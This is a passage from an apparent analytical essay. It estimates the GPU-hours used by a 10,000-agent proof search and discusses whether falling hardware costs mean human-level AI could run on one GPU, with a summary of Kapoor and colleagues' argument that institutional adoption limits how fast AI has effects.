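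The problem did not necessarily need thousands of GPUs. If each agent used as much of a GPU as a DeepSeek R1 user, at 54 users per B300, the whole search took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Six B300s, enough to hold a model the size of Kimi K3, could have done the same work in under four months by running the agents in turns. The real number of GPU-hours is probably much higher, since agents on long jobs use more memory than chat users and OpenAI's model may be bigger. Even so, once there are enough GPUs to hold the model, adding more mostly makes the work faster.

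The result also doesn't show that one GPU would be enough for human-level AI. A search by 10,000 agents, with a computer to check the proof, is different from one mind that can do whatever a person can. There is better evidence that hardware needs are falling, because better software and smaller models account for much of the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score. If that continues, models as capable as those that need twenty GPUs today may fit on one in a few years. The best models at that time may still need more, because companies tend to use such savings to make the next model more capable.

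Even if all four premises are true and a single GPU can run a human-level AI, its effects on the world could come slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive, because they have to change how they work before they can benefit. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The cost of checking AI's work could also slow its effects, because it limits how many jobs AI can take over.

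Kapoor and colleagues' argument fits a hospital or a law firm better than it fits mathematics, where 10,000 agents could produce a proof without any institution changing its habits. The argument would be weaker still if AI took over AI research, because an AI company could then improve its software without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they don't assume it would lead to superintelligence.
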